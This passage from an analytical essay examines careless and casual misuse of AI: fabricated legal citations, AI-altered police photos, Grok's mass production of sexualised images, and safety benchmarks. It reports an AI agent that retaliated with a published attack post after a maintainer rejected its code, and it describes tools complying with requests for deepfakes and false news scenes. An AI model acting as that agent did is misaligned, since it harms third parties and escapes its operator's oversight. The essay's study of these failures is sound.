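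Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case when a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and occasionally when AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't cover every fake citation, so the true number is higher. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. Some of the growth in recorded cases may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more often.

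Of the 1,492 American cases, Vaquill counted 885 in which people represented themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the first widely publicised case, in 2023, would "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake, but he later called this assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

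The harm is usually modest. The median penalty or fee award in US cases involving a lawyer was $3,000, counting only cases that led to one. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. But a New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned that the mistakes waste the court's and the other side's time and money, and may damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on fake opinions.

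The stakes were much higher in a New Mexico murder case, where the lawyer Stephen Aarons was appealing on behalf of a man serving a life sentence. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other material from the trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's supreme court held him in contempt in September 2026, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. A public defender has taken over the appeal, which is still pending.

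Aarons called it "an honest mistake" and said he had not understood how much AI could invent. If so, he was negligent rather than reckless. One justice found this hard to believe and told him that lawyers' reliance on hallucinations was in the news every day.

Knowing about the risk doesn't always prevent careless use. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

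Some lawyers in the database did worse than fail to check their citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that became the standard warning, two lawyers stood by their invented cases and submitted fake copies of the opinions. The judge found they had acted in bad faith. Vaquill notes that courts in several later cases said they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been open about the error. Careless lawyers therefore have the same reason as hoaxers to confess early.

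Institutions can be careless too. In September 2026, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted an AI-altered picture of a recovered Fender bass guitar on Facebook. A member of staff had thought the photograph too blurry and used AI to sharpen it, and the tool had added the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. The post correctly described the guitar as a Fender and valued it at NZ$4,299, but commenters noticed the Squier logo and mocked the valuation. The details come from News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ.

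Police deleted the post and said the edit had broken their rules. Their policy is to label AI output and name the tool unless there is an operational reason not to. A label would have warned the public, but the staff member would also have had to compare the two pictures to notice the logo. Nobody was hurt, though the same mistake in a picture of a suspect's face or a number plate could lead people to pursue the wrong person.

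Police1 describes a similar case at another police department, in Maine, where an officer used ChatGPT on a photograph of seized drugs without asking his superiors. The chatbot changed the text on the packaging and removed some items, but the department didn't notice until hundreds of people had commented. Such cases are easy to find because the public can see the pictures, but people outside the police can't easily see a bad AI summary in a case file.

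### Delegating without supervision

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code, and he rejected it. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. In the post, it accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because he didn't want contributions from AI agents.

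The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of one of Shambaugh's posts, quotes the operator's statement. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, and supervised it with "five to ten word replies". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it.

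When the agent messaged the operator about comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to its attack post, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. It stayed active for six days after the post. Failing to foresee the post may have been negligent, but leaving the agent unsupervised after learning about it looks more like recklessness.

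The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

The operator's account may be false. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. By those estimates, there is a 25% chance that this was ordinary harassment rather than careless delegation.

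The same uncertainty makes it hard to measure how common such cases are. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from humans posing as agents. A count of harmful acts by agents could therefore include many by humans. It could also be missing some acts by agents, since they may do damage that nobody traces back to them.

In a related case of careless reliance on AI, the technology site Ars Technica had to withdraw an article about the affair because it contained quotations invented by AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

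### Misuse or accident

It is unclear whether any of this should count as misuse. The police employee wanted a sharper photograph but got one with a false logo, and the trial summary Aarons wanted included witnesses who never existed. On one view, these products are faulty and their developers have a duty to fix them. A developer can improve a tool once for everyone, whereas teaching millions of people to distrust it is slow and unreliable. Calling the user's mistake "misuse" also gives the developer an excuse for not fixing the tool.

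Even tools made for lawyers hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering. If 17% of answers contained an error, and errors occurred independently, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Newer systems may do better, but it is hard to blame users for every mistake when a product has that error rate.

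The opposing view is that a threat model exists to forecast harm, so it should include anyone who can foreseeably cause it. Microsoft takes this view when it tells engineers to plan for "accidental misuse". Developers can make Grok refuse to unmask people only if they foresee that users will ask it to and believe the result. A developer who treats such cases as accuracy problems may make the model better at drawing faces, which would only make the false identification more convincing.

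Better products also won't remove the need to check, since an agent that follows its instructions can still do damage if they are wrong. American courts still hold lawyers responsible for checking what they sign, whichever tool they used.

How to divide the duty depends on who could have prevented the harm most easily:

| Case | What the user could have done | What a company could have done |
|---|---|---|
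| **Officers' portraits** | Looked up the police's photographs | Detected the watermark and labelled the graphic |
| **Minneapolis face** | Not treated an invented face as evidence | Refused to remove the mask |
| **Murder appeal** | Read the transcript | Linked each statement to a page of the transcript |
| **Bass guitar** | Compared the picture with the original | Warned that the tool redraws details |
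| **Attack on Shambaugh** | Read the post before the agent published it | Made the agent ask for approval before publishing |

The user's duty is strongest in the murder appeal, where Aarons was a professional, had the transcript and was acting for a man facing life in prison. It is weaker for many of the 885 self-represented litigants, who may not know how to look up a case. The company's duty is strongest in the Minneapolis case, where users asked for something the tool could not do and no amount of checking could have made the invented face real.

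Developers should therefore include careless users in their threat models, even if they don't call them misusers. Calling them misusers suggests refusing their requests and suspending their accounts, which doesn't help someone like the treasurer. But treating his mistake purely as a product failure may leave nobody responsible for making sure he reads the fire rules.

### The comparison with negligent insiders

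Computer security guidance from bodies such as NIST and the Software Engineering Institute has long covered accidents as well as attacks. A negligent insider is someone with legitimate access who does damage without meaning to, such as an employee who emails customer records to the wrong address.

Many of the defences against careless employees, such as limited access and backups, also work against thieves. Afterwards, the employer usually gives a careless employee training, whereas a thief may face a police investigation. Security teams can therefore plan for negligence without accusing anyone of malice, which partly addresses the worry about the word "misuse".

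Pennington (2026) reports in *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* that New Zealand police repeatedly broke their own safeguards when they used generative AI in investigations in 2024 and 2025. According to News Wire, the force stopped a trial of the transcription tool Whisper in March 2025 because of misuse, then started using it again in September. Police acknowledged that switching it off had made staff more likely to use unapproved alternatives, which are hard for a force to monitor.

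Training has limits too. The false quotations came from the chairman of a firm's AI subcommittee, and Brinsa writes that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. A firm could instead refuse to file any brief until a second person has opened every cited case. This would take time on every brief, including the accurate ones, but it wouldn't depend on the author noticing his own mistake.

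The comparison is weaker for a company that offers a chatbot to the public. An employer knows its staff, controls their accounts and can see whether someone has approved a document. The chatbot company sees a request for a summary of the fire rules but not the email to two hundred tenants. It can display sources and warnings about errors, but it can't make anyone read them.

Shambaugh's case falls between the two, because the agent's operator had the control an employer would have but no employer's rules to follow. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. They also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator had considered the risk to themselves, but this setup left the agent free to publish anything about other people.

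## Sexualised images requested casually on a mass scale

A sexualised deepfake can humiliate a woman even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, whereas most hoaxes do harm only if somebody believes them. In the winter of 2025–26, users of X got Grok, the platform's chatbot, to make such images in enormous numbers, and many treated it as a joke. The episode is an important test of the critics' case because the users needed almost no skill and the harm to a single victim could be serious.

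### The trend on X

According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and spreading a sexualised deepfake used to require finding a capable tool, getting a picture of the person, generating the fake in private and then posting it somewhere else. On X, a user could reply to someone's photo with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread. This removed several points at which a casual user might have lost interest or reconsidered.

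Users had been requesting sexualised images for months, but on 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that made real photos easier to alter, Newswav reports. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controlled X and Grok's developer, xAI, joined in by posting a generated picture of himself. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

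Musk also reposted generated pictures of other people, including Bill Gates, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. This probably encouraged people to see the trend as a joke, but many of the women in the images did not see it that way. Conger and colleagues quote one who told Grok to delete a picture of her and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission."

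On 9 January (8 January according to the *Times*), X responded by restricting Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

### How many images were sexualised

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives the total:

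**12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million**

Eleven days contain 15,840 minutes, so this is about 190 images a minute.

Sampling error matters very little. With a sample of 20,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Scaling those up to the full set gives about 23,000 images, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

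The definition of a sexualised image matters much more than the sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as more explicit content. If one in ten of these images were ordinary swimwear pictures, leaving them out would lower the total by 300,000, ten times the margin of error. Mistakes by the AI tool could also change the total by more than the sampling error.

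CCDH did not examine the users' prompts or whether anyone had consented, so its total may include pictures of invented people and pictures that users requested of themselves. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual, but CCDH's data can't establish that.

There is some reason to think that most were. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. But these figures cover every kind of request, including many to check a fact, so they are only indirect evidence about consent.

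Conger and colleagues estimated a lower figure of 1.8 million, or at least 41% of 4.4 million images. They took 525,000 images from the first week of January, used one AI model to find those of women and another to judge whether those were sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. Their estimate is deliberately conservative and leaves out men. CCDH's figure for women alone was just under 2 million, so the two estimates are closer than they appear from the headlines.

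Other counts vary with the definition and the dates:

| Who counted | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bouchaud** | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal attire | 53% |
| **Conger and colleagues** | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| **CCDH** | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% |
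| **Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher** | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and TechSpot reports that she classed 85% of the images as sexualised. Her hourly rate is lower than CCDH's average of about 11,400, but her percentage is higher, so the two analyses must have used different totals.

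Even with this uncertainty, the episode was large. If only one in fifty of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed to it and was badly distressed, that would still be 36,000 images in nine days, each doing serious harm to somebody. Sexualised images complicate the argument over frequent small harms and rare severe ones, because they can be both frequent and severe for the victim. McGlynn and colleagues, whom Fontana and colleagues cite, interviewed 75 people about image-based sexual abuse and found harms that included isolation and broken relationships.

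### Before and after the limits

Far fewer sexualised images appeared on X after the first limit. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing at the turn of the year, but less than 10% did by 13–14 January. Verified users made 22% of the images before the first limit and nearly all of them afterwards.

These figures imply a large fall in volume. If verified users had kept making as many images as before and nobody new had subscribed, the total would have dropped to 22% of its earlier level. The share in minimal attire also fell to a fifth, so the number of such images would have dropped to about 4%. The true fall was probably smaller, because some people may have subscribed to keep using the tool.

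The cause of the fall is harder to establish. Much of it had happened by the time X announced the second limit, so X may have tightened its filters before saying so. But users may also have been losing interest in the joke, and the publicity may have frightened some of them off. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. Nobody can separate these causes, because there is no comparable group of users who weren't subject to the limits.

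The figures also cover only what the Grok account posted in public. The limits did not apply to Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private, so some of the apparent fall may have been people moving to places researchers couldn't see. Conger and colleagues found that even in public, after the second limit, the account largely ignored the most common request but still fulfilled slightly different ones.

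### Requests in February and March

Fontana and colleagues studied the sexualised images Grok was still producing. X had refused their request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they used ten of their own accounts to sample Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations and were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualising a real person at a user's request. One researcher checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the conversations analysed.

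Excluding the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share only slightly, to 2.94%. The researchers could not retrieve the images for another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed because they were abusive. If all of these had been confirmed cases, the share would have been 5.8%.

The 65% and 3% figures aren't comparable, because CCDH counted anyone in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Their data all come from after both limits, so they can't show whether the problem shrank. They also can't show how often Grok refused, because the researchers analysed only conversations in which it produced an image.

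The confirmed cases came from 839 users, about 4% of those who had asked Grok for an image. Of these users, 669 appeared only once, which is consistent with a casual request. But the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%, an average of 34 each. According to CIR's *Grok'd*, prolific posters were also responsible for a substantial share of the abuse in January.

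The true number of one-time users is probably lower than it looks, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations and a person who had made ten requests might have appeared once. Even so, the pattern suggests that suspending the most persistent accounts could remove a large part of the abuse with little effect on anyone else, while the tool itself needs to refuse requests from the hundreds of people who ask occasionally.

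These requests are hard to filter because many were for small edits that could look innocent on their own, and about three-quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of edit. Fontana and colleagues recommend that platforms check the whole exchange, including the original photo and the result, before posting anything.

### Why people make such images

Little is known about what most of these users wanted. Some of the most direct evidence still comes from Australian interviews by Flynn and colleagues, in which makers spoke of teasing, curiosity and their friends' attention. Interviews with ten makers can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. Even if the ten had been a random sample, a motive shared by one in ten makers would have had about a 35% chance of not coming up.

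The motives differ in how closely they involve the victim's suffering:

| Motive | What the maker wants | Whether harm is the aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Joking** | A laugh, often from friends | Not always, but the victim's embarrassment may be the joke |
| **Curiosity** | To see what the tool can do | No |
| **Status** | Attention or approval from others | No, though it gives a reason to share the image |
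| **Sexual interest** | Gratification | Usually not |
| **Money** | Payment for images, or extortion | No for sales; yes for extortion, which works by threatening harm |
| **Revenge** | The victim's distress or disgrace | Yes |

Someone who wanted an image purely for sexual gratification could have used Grok's app in private. Those who asked in a public reply on X may have wanted an audience, or wanted the woman to see the picture, since it appeared beneath her own post. They may also have just used whatever was most convenient.

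The choice of targets suggests that the requests were not all harmless fun. About 81% of the people targeted in Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases appeared to be women. In Bouchaud's sample, only three in ten profile pictures showed a face, but about 83% of the requesters with such pictures appeared to be men. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* (Fedorczyk, 2026) connects the requests to a wider culture of online misogyny. Amusement and misogyny can both explain a request, since a man can find such a picture funny and also enjoy demeaning a woman.

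In schools, the maker and the victim often know each other, which makes status and revenge more plausible motives than among strangers. Money can also be a motive. In 2025, Spanish police investigated a 17-year-old accused of making and selling fake nudes of 16 female classmates (Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*). Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over images made with Grok, and say the people responsible used one plaintiff's high school yearbook and homecoming photos (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

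Pupils may not realise that a yearbook photo could be used for abuse until it happens to someone they know. Bouchaud found a similar vulnerability on X, where teenagers posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit, and strangers replied with abusive requests. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that most of the risks had only proposed remedies, few of which had been built or tested.

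### Whether these users are low-intent

The definition of a low-intent user fits many of these people badly, though it literally covers them because they wanted a laugh, attention or gratification and not somebody's distress. The student's picture of the burning gym does harm only if somebody believes it, but a man who posts a sexualised picture of a woman without asking her has already done the thing she objects to. He may not think of it as harm, but better luck would not have prevented it.

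Most makers could also foresee objections. In a US survey that Fontana and colleagues cite, Brigham and colleagues found strong opposition to making and sharing such images. Someone who expects the woman to object and posts the picture anyway is in much the same position as the man who made a fake nude of his colleague.

There are exceptions. Some people edited pictures of themselves, and others may have had a friend's permission. A young teenager may not understand how the picture will affect a classmate. Politicians made up about 5% of the targets in Fontana and colleagues' cases, and Donald Trump was one of the most frequent, so some requests were probably meant to mock the powerful. Someone mocking a politician has a better excuse than someone targeting a private person, although the image can still degrade the politician.

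For a developer planning safeguards, though, the users' effort may matter more than their intent. AI Forensics stresses that users didn't have to trick Grok, because simple, direct requests were enough. A safeguard that only has to stop these can be much weaker than one built to withstand experts. Typical users in this episode are best described as deliberate but casual. They meant to do what they did, but many would probably have given up if Grok had refused.

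This supports the critics' complaint that threat models focus too much on skilled attackers. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under EU law assessed Grok. One of the reports described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. A company that attributes such material mainly to determined offenders may overlook what ordinary users will ask a chatbot for.

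The support is only partial, because xAI may have understood the risk and accepted it. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. The states claim that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Virginia alleges that the companies saw a market opportunity. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If the states are right, the main failure was a commercial decision, and a better list of threat actors would not have prevented it.

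### Motive and consent in the law

Under English law, these offences largely don't depend on motive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create or request an intimate fake of an adult without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consents. The government brought this offence into force only after the Grok trend had begun. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence. It is more serious if the person sharing the image intends to cause distress or has a sexual purpose, but the basic offence requires neither.

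A man who made a fake nude of his colleague to amuse the office could therefore be guilty before he showed it to anyone. Saying he was joking would not help him, because what matters is whether he reasonably believed she had agreed. The rule also suits a tool like Grok because it covers the request itself, whichever account posts the result.

But the law applies only if the picture counts as intimate. AI Forensics points out that laws limited to sexually explicit content miss other images that can violate a woman, such as one that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Swimwear is hard to classify under a criminal law, as it was in CCDH's count. A wide definition may cover trivial edits, while a narrow one leaves out pictures that a user requested to humiliate someone.

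The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 mainly targets publication. For a fake of an adult, the offence requires that the person published it knowingly and without consent, and either intended to cause harm or caused it. Someone who publishes a fake as a joke can therefore be guilty if it harms the victim, even if they intended no harm. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report.

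People who only request images face less legal risk under this law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual fakes, found that members knew the Act covers platforms and people who share images, but not those who request them. This distinction is hard to apply on X, where the user makes the request and Grok's account publishes the picture. A defendant might argue that xAI was the publisher. X says that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

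Early evidence doesn't show that the Act discouraged requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared the number of posts on a 4chan board for adult image requests with a model's estimate of how many there would otherwise have been. After the House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2025, the board received on average about 3,300 more posts than the model predicted. But MrDeepfakes, a large deepfake site, closed at about the same time, and its users may have moved to the board. The people on such boards are also more committed than someone who tries a joke on X, and may be harder to deter.

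The right to have an image removed does little good if a platform ignores reports. In a 2024 test that Fontana and colleagues describe, Qiwei and colleagues reported images on X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When they reported images for breach of copyright instead, X removed them quickly. The 48-hour rule is meant to end such delays, and the UK now has a similar rule. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU law sets no fixed deadline.

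The EU has instead acted against the tools, with an amendment to its AI Act that has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026. The user's motive is irrelevant to such a ban, because it aims to keep the product from people who want it for a joke as well as those who want revenge. The ban is easiest to apply to an app that does nothing else, and harder to apply to a general image editor, which has many harmless uses. Much will depend on what safeguards regulators expect such an editor to have.

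Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that direct people to these apps. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50, including 46 women, were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. They found manipulated images still online for only eight members, all of them women. For another 22, they found pages that linked the members' names or portraits to a tool for making sexual deepfakes. Those pages make it easy for even a curious visitor to produce a new image.

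### What regulators have decided

In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The investigation examined whether the companies obtained valid consent to use people's personal information in deepfakes (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation*). This approach puts the duty to obtain consent on the company, so it doesn't matter whether the user was joking.

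Ofcom has taken longer. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding on whether X met its duties. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI, the chatbot's developer, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, so the investigation covers only the platform. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints about such content.

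The European Commission's investigation is also unresolved. AI Forensics warned in January that the Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own website and apps, so the company could still offer there what it restricted on X. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess and reduce their risks, while the ban can also apply to small apps that no large platform owns. Neither law will change what casual users can do until regulators enforce it.

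## Tests of safeguards against ordinary requests

Far fewer sexualised images appeared on X after the platform limited Grok, so even simple safeguards may stop many casual users. Most hoaxes are harder to prevent because they start with requests that look harmless. In tests with plainly worded requests, image and video tools produced more than half of the false news scenes analysts asked for. Later safeguards have weaknesses too, since detectors miss many AI images and warnings often come after a post has spread.

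### What a request gives away

A teenager playing the "homeless man" prank uploads a photo of the family sofa and asks an image tool to add a stranger. A charity designing a poster about homelessness could upload a similar photo and type the same words. The prank does harm only when the teenager texts the picture to his mother and tells her that a man has got in, and the image tool never receives that text.

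A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because no filter can separate identical requests. A rule against adding strangers to images of living rooms would block the charity's request along with the prank.

The company can sometimes find clues outside the request. A teenager may have told the chatbot earlier that he wants to scare his mother, or one account may have asked for intruders in ten different living rooms. A filter that covers the whole conversation or the account's history could act on these clues, but most pranksters have no reason to tell the chatbot what they are planning.

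Requests for sexualised images are much easier to judge from their wording alone. Refusing to make a picture of a colleague in underwear makes sense whatever the user's motive, and a developer can accept some wrongful refusals because the harm is so serious.

Harm is hardest to predict from a careless user's request, because everyone who asks for a summary wants an accurate one. A safeguard for careless users like the treasurer therefore has to work on the answer rather than the request.

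### Plain requests for false news scenes

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested the video generator Sora 2 for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They took 20 false claims that had recently spread online and entered each as a plain statement. One was that a German official had secretly agreed to accept 500,000 migrants a year from Britain.

Sora made a video for 11 of the 20 claims on the first attempt. When it refused, the analysts tried up to two other wordings, which produced videos for five more claims and brought the total to the headline figure of 80%. The first-attempt rate of 55% is a better guide to what happens when a casual user gives up after one refusal. With only 20 claims, the true first-attempt rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%.

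The analysts had also left out six claims about named public officials, because OpenAI's policy was to decline to make videos of public figures. If Sora had refused all six, its rate for first attempts would have been 11 out of 26, or 42%.

For a similar test reported in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims, nine of them involving public figures. It illustrated all 30 at the first attempt. A tool that refused one in ten such requests would have about a 4% chance of complying with all 30. In three cases the tool added convincing details that the analysts hadn't requested, such as the name of a restaurant chain's chief executive on a post she never wrote.

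Voice assistants varied more. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that two voiced false claims in about half of the tests, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time.

| Tool | Date of report | How often it produced the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Sora 2** (video) | October 2025 | 11 of 20 at the first attempt, 16 of 20 within three |
| **Nano Banana Pro** (images) | December 2025 | 30 of 30 at the first attempt |
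| **ChatGPT Voice** (audio) | February 2026 | 45% |
| **Gemini Live** (audio) | February 2026 | 50% |
| **Alexa+** (audio) | February 2026 | Never |

These tests show what a tool will make but don't measure how much harm follows. A comedian might want a fake announcement from a soft-drink company as much as a propagandist would. The Sora and Nano Banana Pro tests also included no harmless requests, so a tool that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

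All the claims in the Sora and Nano Banana Pro tests were already in NewsGuard's database. A developer could catch many of them by checking requests against a list of known falsehoods, and NewsGuard concludes in its audio audit that access to accurate news sources can stop assistants from spreading false claims. NewsGuard sells such data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Because the student made up the burning gym that morning, even a very good list wouldn't include it.

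RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) offers a little evidence on such scenes. It relays a *Guardian* report that researchers got Sora to make videos of bomb scares and mass shootings, although Sora's terms prohibited content that promotes violence. A fake video of a bomb scare at a real school could do much more damage than a picture of a fire.

A company can also withdraw a tool that makes hoaxes easy. In July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that could make realistic false pictures of real places. Users made misleading images with it, and Google withdrew it within a day, according to OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026). Users lost little when Google removed the feature, since few people need invented images in a map. They would lose far more if a company withdrew a general image generator.

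Text chatbots pose a different risk because a careless user may believe a false answer and pass it on. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of chatbots with 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although the AI summaries above some search results called for more caution. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) describes an earlier audit, from January 2026, in which 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The chatbots may have improved by the summer, but the two tests used different claims, so they don't establish a trend.

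### Benchmarks that assume a malicious user

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to testing requests from ordinary people than most work on dangerous capabilities. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes its assumed user as "naive or moderately knowledgeable", with malicious or vulnerable intent. A vulnerable user might be someone thinking of hurting themselves. The benchmark therefore does not assume a skilled user, but it leaves out people who mean no harm to anyone.

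The official test has 12,000 unpublished prompts covering twelve hazards, from violent crime to defamation. Software judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules, and MLCommons grades a system mostly by comparing it with a reference built from two of the safest small open-weight models. It lists these grades for English:

| Grade | Responses that break the rules | Systems |
|---|---|---|
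| **Excellent** | Fewer than 0.1% | None |
| **Very Good** | Less than half as many as the reference | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| **Good** | Between half and 1.5 times as many | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and five others |
| **Fair** | More than 1.5 times as many | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, without output filters |
| **Poor** | More than three times as many | OLMo 7b |

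These systems all date from 2024, so their grades are a poor guide to today's models. But both Mistral systems rose from Fair to Good when they ran with a filter, which suggests that a filter in the product can make up for a weaker model. Some providers also prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results, and its French edition lists a preview of Grok 3 among the systems affected.

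AILuminate's second test consists of deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that nearly every system scored lower on it than on the first test, some by a full grade or more. Chat models therefore resist plain harmful requests better than skilled attacks, which is reassuring about casual users who make such requests.

The MLCommons safety test is weaker evidence about the low-intent users in the case reports. It is limited to single exchanges in text, so it can't cover cases like the picture of a wolf or the video of a minister. The experts who wrote its prompts also made them clear-cut, unlike the request for an image of a stranger on the sofa.

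One of the twelve hazards is relevant to careless reliance. Under it, a response fails if it gives financial, medical, legal or electoral advice without a disclaimer, or describes something dangerous as completely safe. A wrong summary of the fire rules could pass if it ended with a suggestion to consult a professional, and the treasurer would probably still send it to his tenants without consulting one.

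A newer benchmark leaves out low-intent users more openly. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on the same subjects. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits questions where the right response is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context. The company plans to cover non-consensual sexual imagery later.

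This is a sensible way to start, because graders can't mark a refusal as correct until they agree that the request was wrong. But it excludes nearly everything that pranksters and satirists ask for. A company could rank first in the index even if its image tool would produce a fake picture of a stranger sitting on anyone's sofa.

### What stricter refusals would cost

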